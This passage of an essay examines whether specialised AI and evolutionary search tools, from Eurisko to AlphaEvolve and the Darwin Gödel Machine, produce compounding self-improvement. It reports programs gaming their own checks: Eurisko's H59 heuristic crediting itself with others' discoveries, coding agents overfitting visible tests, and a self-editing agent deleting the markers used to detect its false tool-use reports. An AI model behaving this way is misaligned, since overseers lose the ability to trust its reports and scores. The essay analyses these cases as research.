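But in half of those cases, a thicker plank breaks where a thinner one holds, which is absurd. If thicker planks are never weaker, four cases remain: all three hold, only the thinnest breaks, only the thickest holds, or all three break. The cautious method now succeeds in two of the four and the bold method in three.

The theorem therefore doesn't prevent one method from doing well across most of engineering, where similar designs tend to perform similarly. Most of the problems it averages over have no such pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. It does imply that a method can beat blind guessing only by exploiting some regularity in the problem, such as the rule about thickness. The people who set up the search can build in knowledge of this regularity when they choose how to describe the candidates. Koza found that this often took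 little expertise. Many of his 76 results used the standard formats of the field, such as the list of parts and connections that circuit simulators already accept. This makes it more plausible that genetic programming could spread to new fields that have evaluators.

### How much depends on the evaluator

The table sets out the people's part in each case and the evaluator that the search relied on.

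| Case | Who chose the problem | Evaluator | Who saw that the result mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koza's circuits | His team, often from existing patents | Circuit simulator | Earlier inventors, or his team when the result was new |
| Satellite antenna | NASA's engineers | Antenna simulator, then a test chamber | NASA's engineers |
| Fish oil for Raynaud's disease | Swanson | None during the search, then a clinical study | Swanson |
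| Eureqa | Schmidt and Lipson | A formula that compares equations with measured motion | Physicists, long before |
| Adam | King's team | Yeast-growth experiments | King's team |
| GNoME | DeepMind's researchers | DFT calculations | Chemists who examine the list |
| A-Lab | Its team, from a database of predictions | X-ray measurements with automatic analysis | Chemists, who still disagree |

The circuits and the antenna fit the claim that these tools invent only where an evaluator is quick to run and its scores match real-world results. Szabo's argument that evolutionary search can learn only what its simulator contains also explains them well. GNoME fits the claim too. Its evaluator is quick to run but less accurate, and chemists have confirmed a small part of the very long list of materials it has predicted.

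Adam shows that physical experiments can serve as the evaluator in place of a simulator. A single experiment took days, but the robot ran so many at once that the average time per result was short. Its measurements were also accurate enough for a narrow question about which gene does what. A-Lab used physical experiments too, but its automatic reading of X-ray patterns caused disputes, so real-world testing doesn't guarantee an accurate score.

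Swanson's link is an exception because the idea came before any test, although a person had it. Software can also propose such links without an evaluator, but people then have to decide which ones are worth a clinical trial, and there can easily be more proposals than trials that anyone will pay for. Smit and Garcia (2026) similarly argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that AI's predictions become real materials only when combined with deep chemical insight.

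The narrow route would be more plausible if specialised tools could improve the evaluators. Margraf's program did this on a small scale when it used laboratory measurements to expose an error in GNoME's results that came from DFT. A-Lab's record of failed recipes could similarly help correct programs that overestimate what chemists can make. But Margraf and his colleagues had to realise that disorder was the problem before they could train a program to predict it. In none of the seven cases did a program choose the problem or recognise the value of the answer. Seven well-known cases can't prove that no program could do so, and the builders of these tools mostly weren't trying to automate those steps.

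### A missing measurement

None of these cases shows how much a specialised tool speeds up invention in an ordinary company. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to have measured this. It described a large American firm that gave an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 of its scientists in random order. The tool supposedly led scientists to discover 44 per cent more materials and file 39 per cent more patents, and raised the firm's product innovation by 17 per cent.

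The author was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). After an internal review, MIT disowned the paper in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The repository that hosted the paper later removed it, according to The Atlantic. Two MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, made their own doubts public because the paper was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science. Any estimate that used the 44 per cent figure needs another source. A tool of this kind may well help a firm's scientists that much, but this would have to be tested.

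## Do gains compound when a program improves its own methods?

Eureqa worked faster when it could start from pieces of laws it had already found, but people had to choose the pieces. Other programs reuse their own discoveries, change their own search rules, or design the kind of chip that later programs run on. If each improvement made the next one easier, specialised programs could cause a singularity in the broad sense without waiting for people to improve them.

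### Fading, steady and rising gains

Suppose the first round of self-improvement makes a program 10 per cent better, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent, and so on. After three rounds the program is 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 ≈ 1.18 times as good as it was at the start. The total gain levels off near 21 per cent, however many rounds follow. Gains from the optimising compiler level off in the same way.

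A steady gain of 1 per cent a round looks worse at first, but it doubles performance about every 70 rounds. If the gain itself grows by one percentage point each round, performance doubles by the twelfth round. The table shows performance as a multiple of the starting level.

| Rounds | Fading (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | Steady (1% each time) | Rising (1%, 2%, 3%, …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
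| 10 | 1.21 | 1.10 | 1.70 |
| 70 | 1.21 | 2.01 | about 780 million |

Counted by rounds, only rising gains run away. Counted in months, steady gains can run away too, if a better program also finishes its rounds sooner. Suppose the first round takes a month and each gain of 1 per cent speeds up all later rounds by 1 per cent. The time for an endless series of rounds is then

1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 months

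In practice, some part of each round, such as a physical test, would stop getting faster long before that.

A program closes a round when it uses its improved method to make the next improvement. A program that invents a faster sorting routine has made a gain, but it doesn't close a round until the routine helps it invent something else. Telling the three patterns apart takes several closed rounds, and most of the programs described below have closed very few.

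### AM runs out of good ideas

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began the best-known early attempt to build a self-improving program. He started with AM, which explored elementary mathematics. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. One was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to look for extreme cases. AM reversed multiplication to get the divisors of a number, looked for extreme cases, and arrived at the numbers with only two divisors, which are the primes. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems in one hour.

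AM's gains then faded. After about 200 discoveries, many of them good, the share of new concepts worth having fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10. The program began to define things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought this happened because his heuristics suited sets and AM had moved on to numbers. When he added some new heuristics by hand, the share rose slightly. He decided that the next program should find its own heuristics.

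### How Eurisko changed its own rules

That program, Eurisko, stores a heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a record with labelled slots (Lenat, 1983). The slots hold the conditions under which the heuristic applies, the actions it recommends, the name of its creator, and a "worth" between 0 and 1,000 that depends on how useful the heuristic has been. Because a heuristic is itself a concept, one heuristic can modify another.

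Lenat traces one such change. A heuristic labelled H12 had a good record, which triggered another heuristic for generalising anything that had often succeeded. A third, which applied because H12 joined its conditions with "and", replaced the "and" with "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often than H12's, but it was truly relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. After trying them out, it permanently kept a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, along with a version of one other.

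This completed a round of self-improvement, because Eurisko would now change heuristics differently. But it gained only a way to avoid one kind of mistake, and Lenat gives no figure for how much that helped.

Lenat's totals for mathematics are more informative. In about 500 hours, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including eleven valuable heuristics and seven useful new kinds of slot. One heuristic was that if you need to reverse an operation even once, it usually pays to look for a fast way to do it. None of the eleven was a powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory. If the gains had compounded, discoveries should have come faster as the heuristics accumulated, but Lenat doesn't say how the rate changed during the run.

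Eurisko could also edit parts of its own code. It found that a fast test for whether two things are equal could sometimes replace a slower one, and a few of these replacements made it more efficient. Most of its edits were useless or introduced bugs. Lenat also let it rewrite the loop that chose its next task, but he says its attempts always resulted in bugs.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's most famous success came in a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of spaceships. The rules were more than a hundred pages long. A ship had about 50 adjustable features, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so nobody could try every combination.

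Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the design at random and simulated a battle between two versions. It then compared the winner with the loser and generated several rules that could explain the difference. It checked these rules against records of old battles, designed new fleets to test the rules that passed, and used the best rules to guide later changes. This is a genetic algorithm that generates its own rules for mutation. One rule it found was that the best choice was nearly always near, but not at, an extreme. By Johnson's count, Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles to arrive at the winning fleet.

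Most of the fleet's 96 ships were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons instead of one huge gun. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko's side lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5 of its 20. By the time the enemy had one ship left, Eurisko had 46. The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko found the value of such a ship by accident, when a lifeboat kept surviving in a simulation after the rest of its fleet was gone.

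Eurisko's fleet won in July 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet made up mostly of fast ships with no armour. Many of the program's detailed design rules no longer applied, but Lenat says that most of the general ones did. The rule about near-extremes quickly led to a ship with almost no defence, which played a key part in the new fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the final tournament rules came out only a week or so before the event, and that a week would not have been long enough in the first year. This is the best evidence that Eurisko's discoveries helped it make later ones, but it shows this happening only once, between two versions of the same game.

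Each morning during that round, Lenat read the night's results, deleted the heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone.

The game may also have been unusually easy to exploit, and Lenat describes what the program found as loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

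Other players found similar weaknesses. Lenat says that a less extreme fleet of the same type came second in 1981. The tournament organiser Doug Housman drafted new rules at the end of that year. In *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), he writes that "rocks" armed with missiles had won the year's tournaments. This fits Eurisko's fleet, whose 75 main ships are hollowed-out asteroids according to collins355's listing in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*. Housman also complains that designers were buying single weapons just to absorb damage, a trick that Eurisko's fleet used too. Some of these players may have copied Eurisko's winning fleet.

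*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* puts the sceptical case directly.

Its author suspects that the wins had more to do with the game than with Eurisko, and that any program able to simulate enough battles would have found a winning fleet. Running an ordinary genetic algorithm on the same game could test this. If it designed an equally good fleet, Eurisko's ability to write heuristics would deserve little credit for the wins.

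### The heuristic that took credit for others' finds

One of the first heuristics Eurisko created, H59, soon reached nearly the highest possible worth score. Lenat could not see why, so he watched it run. Whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, which raised its score even though it had contributed nothing.

Robert Feldt's aircraft brakes had exploited a simulator fault in much the same way, but a self-improving program can also change the safeguards added to it. Eurisko's heuristics could change any of its code, so Lenat eventually locked a small part of the program against modification by the rest. Eurisko could then improve its methods, but it could no longer alter everything it used to judge them. A rise in a program's own scores is therefore poor evidence of compounding unless something outside the program confirms the improvement.

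Another heuristic declared that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should go. Luckily, it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

### Why AM and Eurisko appeared to work

Lenat came to think that AM's early success was close to a fluke. The program stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. Its definition of a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set too. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a list of lists, which is also a sensible idea. Because Lisp is so closely tied to mathematics, small edits to short definitions often produced good mathematics.

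As AM built new concepts from old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of edits mostly produced nonsense. Lenat had the same trouble when he first applied these edits to heuristics. Each heuristic consisted mainly of two blocks of code, some over a page long. Over six years, he split the blocks into dozens of smaller slots, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3. After that, edits began to produce good heuristics.

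Lenat and Brown conclude in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the way a program represents ideas is crucial to what it can discover. Much of the meaning in the concepts these programs found came from the people who designed the representation. Dependence on the representation may also explain why the gains faded, since each success made the next concept longer and harder to edit. To keep improving, a program would have to keep inventing better representations. Eurisko did some of this, adding about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

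Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at MIT, argues in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that the process can also stall if a program cannot use its discoveries as raw material for further ones. AM's move from sets to numbers depended on a heuristic called CANONIZE, which found a standard form for all lists of the same length. CANONIZE, which AM used successfully only once, could recognise only a few patterns, all fixed in advance, and could do nothing with the numbers it had produced.

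Eurisko also needed people's help to move into new subjects. According to LessWrong's account, it needed many new concepts and starting heuristics for each field, which led Lenat to begin Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge.

### What the recovered code has shown

For forty years, outsiders had to rely on Lenat's descriptions of Eurisko because he never released its code. After he died in 2023, an archive of Stanford's old computer files removed the password protection from his files. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives* describes how White_Flame found the programs there that November by searching for file names in Lenat's thesis. Another user soon ran Eurisko "with almost no changes" on a modern version of its original programming system. seveno4's *EURISKO* provides the code and instructions for running it.

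Eurisko was real, and anyone can now examine it, but the central claims about it are harder to check. According to *eurisko lives*, a post on a Traveller forum, the people restoring the program had promised to release the Traveller material later. Even with that material, a faithful repeat of the 1981 run would need the decisions Lenat made each morning. A run without them would be more useful, since it would show how far the program could get by itself.

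### Evolving the evolver

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a more systematic kind of self-improvement in his 1987 diploma thesis. Genetic programming would produce programs that solve a problem, a second level would evolve the programs that vary those programs, a third would evolve the programs that vary the second level's, and so on without limit. Szabo dismissed this idea as useless because of the computing time it would take.

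Later researchers avoided much of the computation by evolving the solutions and the search method in the same run. Bruce Edmonds kept one population of candidate programs and another of the operators that varied them. He tested this on parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and it worked only if the operators preserved enough variety among the candidates. In 2016, Lee Spector and colleagues described a system in which each program contained the code for making its own offspring. They wrote that earlier systems of this kind had not solved hard problems, whereas theirs solved a programming task from a standard set of tests. They said their evidence was anecdotal that the variation methods themselves had improved.

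A much simpler version has worked since the 1970s. In an evolution strategy, a relative of the genetic algorithm, each candidate carries a number that sets how large its mutations are, and its offspring inherit that number with small changes. Suppose the goal is to find the lowest point in a valley. Steps of ten metres are useful from a kilometre away but overshoot from a metre away. Candidates with smaller steps then do better, so the step size shrinks as the search gets closer. On smooth problems, the remaining distance falls by a roughly constant proportion each generation.

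The gains continue steadily over hundreds of rounds without human intervention. But only one setting improves, and the rule for changing it stays the same. Once the search reaches a minimum, the gains stop.

When Lenat used Eurisko to simulate the evolution of animals, random mutation produced almost no progress. Eurisko then identified which changes tended to occur together in improved animals, and made mutations that combined them. Progress became rapid, though Lenat gives no figures. One animal acquired thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation.

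The clearest case of rising gains comes from a 2021 experiment by Luke Metz and colleagues at Google. They used small neural networks as optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in a neural network's adjustable values. These optimisers started out random and trained one another. Progress was slow at first, but it sped up as the optimisers became better at training optimisers. People designed the networks, the training tasks and the selection process, but they didn't have to intervene between rounds. The speed-up doesn't show that gains would keep compounding, because growth that follows an S-curve also accelerates at first before levelling off.

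### AutoML-Zero and Lion

Most recent programs that help improve AI have made a single useful step. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google introduced AutoML-Zero, which evolves complete learning algorithms from simple mathematical operations. The search begins with empty programs and scores each candidate by how well it learns small tasks. It rediscovered linear models, then two-layer neural networks and some refinements that researchers had taken years to develop. On a test of telling two kinds of image apart, the best evolved algorithm was right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a standard two-layer network.

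The gain over the hand-made network was therefore about two percentage points, on a small problem. AutoML-Zero did not complete a cycle of self-improvement, because the algorithms it discovered were not used to run the search that had found them. People wrote that search, listed the permitted operations and chose the tasks.

Three years later, a Google team used a related method to evolve an optimiser called Lion. This time the search started from AdamW, a widely used optimiser that people had designed. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's values small, Lion's rule is

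new value = old value − s × sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

Here g is the current gradient, m is a running average of earlier gradients, and s is the step size. If m is 2 and g is −3, the sum in brackets is 1.5. This is positive, so Lion lowers the value by s, just as it would if the sum were 0.01 or 1,000.

The team reported accuracy gains of up to two percentage points on a standard image test, and up to five times less computing for one kind of training. The advantage was smaller on language models. In 2025, Stanford researchers compared Lion and other new optimisers with a carefully tuned AdamW. The best of them cut training time by only about 10 per cent on the largest models tested.

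Again, the search did not complete a round of self-improvement. The researchers removed redundant steps from the evolved program to obtain Lion, and they had also improved the search since AutoML-Zero. Lion could count as a second round for the team as a whole, but people made the improvements to the search that connected it to the first.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. It treated the search as a single-player game and learned from many attempts. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, it reduced the number of multiplications in the best known method from 49 to 47 for two 4 × 4 matrices, and from 98 to 96 for two 5 × 5 matrices.

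Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's method for multiplying 5 × 5 matrices and used a different search program to reduce the number of multiplications to 95. So one program's discovery built on another's, although people wrote the second program and decided where to apply it. The two gains were about 2 per cent and 1 per cent, and two gains are too few to show a trend.

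AlphaTensor also found ways to multiply large matrices on particular chips 10 to 20 per cent faster than the methods in common use. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, so a faster method could have sped up the training of AlphaTensor's successor. That would have completed one cycle of self-improvement, but DeepMind did not report doing it.

AlphaDev (2023) used a similar approach to shorten the basic instructions for sorting small groups of items. Its program for three items has 17 instructions, one fewer than the previous best. The new routines made sorting up to 70 per cent faster for very short lists, but only about 1.7 per cent for lists of more than 250,000 items. Engineers added them to a standard library that programmers use worldwide. DeepMind reported no second round, and an exhaustive check showed that no shorter program for three items exists with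 the instructions AlphaDev could use.

### AlphaChip

AlphaChip is the most plausible real example of a loop in which a circuit-design program helps make a faster chip, which then helps make a better circuit-design program. Google researchers introduced it in 2020 to arrange the large components on a chip, and Google has since used it on several generations of its AI processors. By Google's figures, AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of one processor, with wiring 3.2 per cent shorter than in human engineers' layouts. It laid out 15 blocks of the next processor with 4.5 per cent shorter wiring, and 25 blocks of the one after that with 6.2 per cent shorter wiring.

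These gains rise, but each one compares AlphaChip with people working on the same chip. They don't measure how much the last chip helped to design the next. Shorter wires also don't make a processor faster by the same percentage. Google trains its large AI models on these processors, but the version of AlphaChip in the original study trained on Nvidia's chips, so its own layouts could not have sped up its training. Engineers and other tools still handled hundreds of other design decisions, the manufacturing and the testing between generations.

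AlphaChip's gains might still compound through experience, because it practises on earlier chips before it starts on a new one. That practice is central to a long dispute over how well AlphaChip works. In 2023, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from Google's publications and code, and found that older search methods and commercial software often did better. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's team had skipped the practice on earlier chips and used much less computing power. Nature reviewed the original paper and left it in place with an addendum in 2024. Critics such as the chip-design researcher Igor Markov still objected that outsiders could not reproduce the main results, partly because Google's chip designs are secret. If Google is right, experience with one chip helps with the next, but nobody outside the company can measure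 by how much.

### Szabo's claim against the record

| Case | Reported gain | Closed rounds | People's part between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko in Traveller | Two tournament wins | One between tournaments, many small ones within runs | Lenat edited the heuristics every morning |
| Self-adjusting step size | Steady progress on smooth problems | Hundreds | None |
| Optimisers that train one another | Faster and faster improvement after a slow start | Many, within one experiment | None |
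| AutoML-Zero | About 2 percentage points over a simple network | None | No second round |
| Lion | Up to 2 percentage points on images, less on language | None | Researchers simplified the result |
| AlphaTensor | 2 fewer multiplications out of 49 or 98 | None by itself | Mathematicians took its result further with another program |
| AlphaDev | 1.7 to 70 per cent faster sorting | None reported | Engineers added the routines to a library |
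| AlphaChip | 3.2 to 6.2 per cent less wiring | None confirmed | Engineers completed, manufactured and tested each chip |

Szabo was wrong to call evolving the evolver useless. A search can improve its own method without a separate run for every candidate, and self-adjusting step sizes have been worth the extra computation for decades. The evidence better supports his expectation that such gains would not run away. The programs that completed many rounds of self-improvement without human help changed only a single setting or one kind of optimiser, within a framework that people had built. Those that produced something more widely useful, such as a sorting routine or a chip layout, either stopped after one step or relied on people to take the next.

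This may be partly because few of their builders were trying to use the programs' gains to improve the programs themselves. DeepMind could have trained a second AlphaTensor using the multiplication methods the first one found, and even a small result would have been informative. If those methods made matrix multiplication 10 per cent faster, and it took up 80 per cent of the training time, the second program would have trained about 8 per cent faster. A runaway would start only if that saving led to a discovery with a larger gain than the first.

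## Is evolutionary search with a language model still narrow AI?

In 2025, DeepMind reported that its program AlphaEvolve had sped up a calculation in the training of Gemini, the language model that AlphaEvolve itself depends on. By contrast, DeepMind never reported using AlphaTensor's methods to train a successor.

AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary coding agent, a genetic algorithm in which a language model writes the variations. If it counts as narrow AI, then a specialised program has already helped to improve its own most important part, which supports the view that narrow tools will bring about a singularity in the broad sense. But the language model inside it is far from narrow, so the improvement may be due to general AI.

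### A language model in place of random mutation

A classical genetic algorithm changes its candidates at random. When the candidates are programs, a mutation might turn a plus into a minus or delete a line, and most changes like that break the program. A language model trained on a lot of code can make changes a programmer might try, such as storing a result that the program keeps recalculating. The evaluator and the selection stay the same.

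In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues compared random mutation with mutation by a language model trained on programmers' edits. They put up to five bugs into a short working program and counted how often a single mutation repaired it. As they added bugs, the success rate of random mutation fell exponentially, and with five bugs it never succeeded. The language model's success rate fell much more slowly. We'd expect an exponential fall from random mutation, because if a random change has one chance in a thousand of fixing any given bug, it has one chance in a quadrillion of fixing five at once.

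Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) showed that this kind of search could find new mathematics. One problem it worked on is equivalent to a puzzle about the card game Set, in which players look for three cards that match in a certain way. With eight features on each card instead of the usual four, the deck has 6,561 cards, and mathematicians want to find the largest collection with no matching triple. The largest known collection had 496 cards until FunSearch evolved a program that builds one with 512.

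FunSearch evolved one short function at a time and needed millions of suggestions from its language model. AlphaEvolve can edit whole files of code in any programming language and typically needs only thousands of suggestions, probably in part because its models are stronger.

### One generation of AlphaEvolve

Before the search begins, people write a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator. Suppose engineers want to multiply large matrices faster on an AI chip. The chip splits each multiplication into blocks. The starting program uses blocks of one fixed size and takes 10 milliseconds. The evaluator checks the program's answers against known ones and then times it.

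This example and its numbers are invented, but the steps of a generation follow *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). AlphaEvolve first draws two good programs from its database. One uses smaller blocks and takes 9.6 milliseconds. The other fetches the next block from memory while the chip is working on the current one, and takes 9.5 milliseconds. AlphaEvolve puts both programs into a prompt, along with the engineers' instructions.

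The language model returns an edit that combines the two ideas. This resembles crossover, except that the model can also rewrite the lines where the two programs would conflict. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, compiles the new program and sends it to the evaluator. If the program fails to compile or gives wrong answers, the search drops it. If it works and runs in 9.1 milliseconds, it goes into the database and may become a parent in a later generation.

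The database also keeps some slower programs, because an idea that scores badly now may prove useful later. It may divide programs into separate populations, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. AlphaEvolve also uses two versions of Gemini, with a fast, cheap one generating many suggestions and a slower, more capable one generating fewer but better ones.

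The search does not change the language model. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that such a search relies on abilities the model already has, without training it on the problem. After a thousand generations, the model has better programs to edit but is no better at editing them. Someone has to train a new model to improve that ability.

### Gains inside Google

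Google had been using AlphaEvolve's results for about a year when it announced the system. The table lists the main figures from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), along with an inference about how each gain could help later rounds of AI development.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Reported gain | How it could help later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity | More computing for every project |
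| A matrix calculation in Gemini's training | 23 per cent faster, which cuts training time by 1 per cent | The next Gemini finishes training sooner |
| FlashAttention, a standard routine in language models | Up to 32.5 per cent faster | Language models cost less to run |
| An arithmetic circuit in an AI processor | Removes unnecessary bits (no figure for speed) | Slightly better chips |

The second row completes a round of self-improvement, because the new Gemini can be used in AlphaEvolve, but the gain is small. Training took 1 per cent less time. A calculation that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so it must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of the training. If a training run lasts 100 days, a 1 per cent saving means the new model is ready one day sooner. Google would need 69 such savings in a row to halve the training time.

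Saving engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising a calculation like this used to take experts weeks, and that AlphaEvolve reduced it to days of automated experiments. If engineers can try five improvements in the time one used to take, the small savings from faster calculations come more often. Those savings could still run out, because there is a limit to how fast each calculation can get.

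A year later, Google DeepMind's update, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (2026), described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI processors, called TPUs. It had taken two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding which data a computer should keep in fast memory. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called one of its circuit designs counterintuitive, but it went into the new chip. He described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies".

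According to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's announcement (2025), the system has been generally available to Google's cloud customers since July 2026. The update also lists gains at other companies, and some of these gains have the form of Hanson's aiding cycles. Substrate, which works on chip manufacturing, made its simulations of printing circuits on silicon several times faster. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, sped up its models of the forces between atoms about fourfold. Other searches could use both as evaluators. Evaluators often limit what a search can find, so a tool that can speed them up in several fields is worth more than its gain in any one field. However, Google published these figures to promote a product, and they don't show whether the faster simulations led to better chips or drugs.

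### Gains in mathematics

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices using 48 multiplications. The method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AlphaTensor's method needs only 47, but it does not work for complex numbers, as AlphaEvolve's does.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because a large matrix can be treated as a 4 × 4 table of smaller ones, and each of those as a table of smaller ones still. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has five such levels, so the two methods need 49⁵ and 48⁵ multiplications:

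(48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90

The new method therefore needs about 10 per cent fewer multiplications. Its running time may not fall by as much, because it also depends on additions and moving data.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve found the multiplication method by evolving a program that searches for such methods, starting from a standard optimiser. The evolved programs matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tried and beat it for 14. On a wider set of more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it about 20 per cent of the time. For example, it found a way to fit 593 equal spheres around a central one in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record.

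By August 2026, researchers were using AlphaEvolve to study how fast matrix multiplication could ever be. For very large matrices, the number of steps grows as the size raised to some power, and mathematicians try to prove that this power is small. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system edits a program that searches for better bounds on the power. Each edited version runs for about five hours on one graphics processor, so running a hundred in a row would take about three weeks. A separate program rechecks the final bound in exact fractions, so the search cannot exploit rounding errors the way Feldt's brake programs exploited their simulator.

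### Which part does the work?

The paper that introduced AlphaEvolve includes ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. The test problems were matrix multiplication and sphere packing. In one test, the language model always received the starting program, so it couldn't build on earlier successes. In another, only a small language model wrote the edits. Each change made the results clearly worse. No test replaced the language model with random mutation, but the experiment by Lehman and colleagues suggests that random mutation would have done very badly.

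Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compared cheap and expensive models. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach the same result, but it cost less overall because each call was so much cheaper. It fell further behind on harder problems. Adding some suggestions from cheap models sometimes gave better results than using the expensive model alone, perhaps because they added variety.

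The evolutionary part may matter less than AlphaEvolve's ablations imply. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni et al., 2026) compared elaborate systems with two much simpler ways of using a language model to search for programs. On mathematical bounds, the simple and complex methods did about equally well when they had the same search space (the set of possible programs). Changing the search space, which people usually choose when they write the starting program and the instructions, made far more difference. However, *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system, reports that its full evolutionary method beat repeated prompting with the same small model. The value of evolution probably varies from problem to problem.

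The most detailed evidence comes from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recorded 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, using five language models on 16 problems from mathematics and programming contests. They sorted more than 10,000 edits into nine types. The most common type only adjusted numbers in the program, such as a step size. Edits that changed a program's basic structure or added an outside library were rarer, but more likely to raise the score.

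Much of the effort was wasted. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same branch of the search, and this share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. This pattern appeared in all four systems, including EvoX, which adjusts its search strategy as it runs.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned their numbers with an ordinary statistical method, which tried only 24 combinations for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best one from the whole run. In the most extreme case, 100 rounds of evolution had reached a score of 0.521, and tuning reached 0.886. A narrow tool could therefore have replaced the later part of many of these searches, but not the earlier part, in which the language model wrote the program worth tuning. A language model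 also chose which numbers to tune.

Another of their tests helps to show where the good ideas came from. They took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best program during a search, and gave each one to a language model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached about three quarters of the original score. The model's existing knowledge and the programs in the prompt had therefore probably already made a good solution easy to find. If the breakthroughs had been lucky accidents, repeating the prompts should usually have produced nothing of value.

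Stronger search also made it easier to exploit the evaluator. On the contest problems, the systems received scores from one set of tests, and the researchers then scored the winning programs on hidden tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems, adapting to the visible tests in ways that did not carry over to the hidden ones. On one problem, a system's visible score rose while its hidden result fell by 1,610 rating points.

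### Agents that edit their own code

AlphaEvolve edits programs that other people or systems use, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, edits its own code. It is named after Schmidhuber's earlier idea of a Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the newer system tests each change instead.

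It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model and the software around it, such as tools for reading and editing files. In each round, an agent from the archive examines its past failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a child. The child then tries to fix real bugs in published software. A child that still works as a coding agent joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

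After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the test problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first. It had better tools for viewing and editing files, and it generated several solutions and chose among them. In a control experiment, the original agent made all the edits, so improvements in coding could not help produce later ones. That version reached 39 per cent. The 11-percentage-point difference is some of the clearest evidence that a program's gains can help it make further gains on a practical task.

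However, the researchers kept the language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents the same throughout. In the terms of the debate with Hanson, the system improved its tools but not its equivalent of a brain. When the researchers asked for fewer false reports of tool use, one agent cheated by removing the markers they used to detect such reports. Lenat had locked part of Eurisko because of the same problem.

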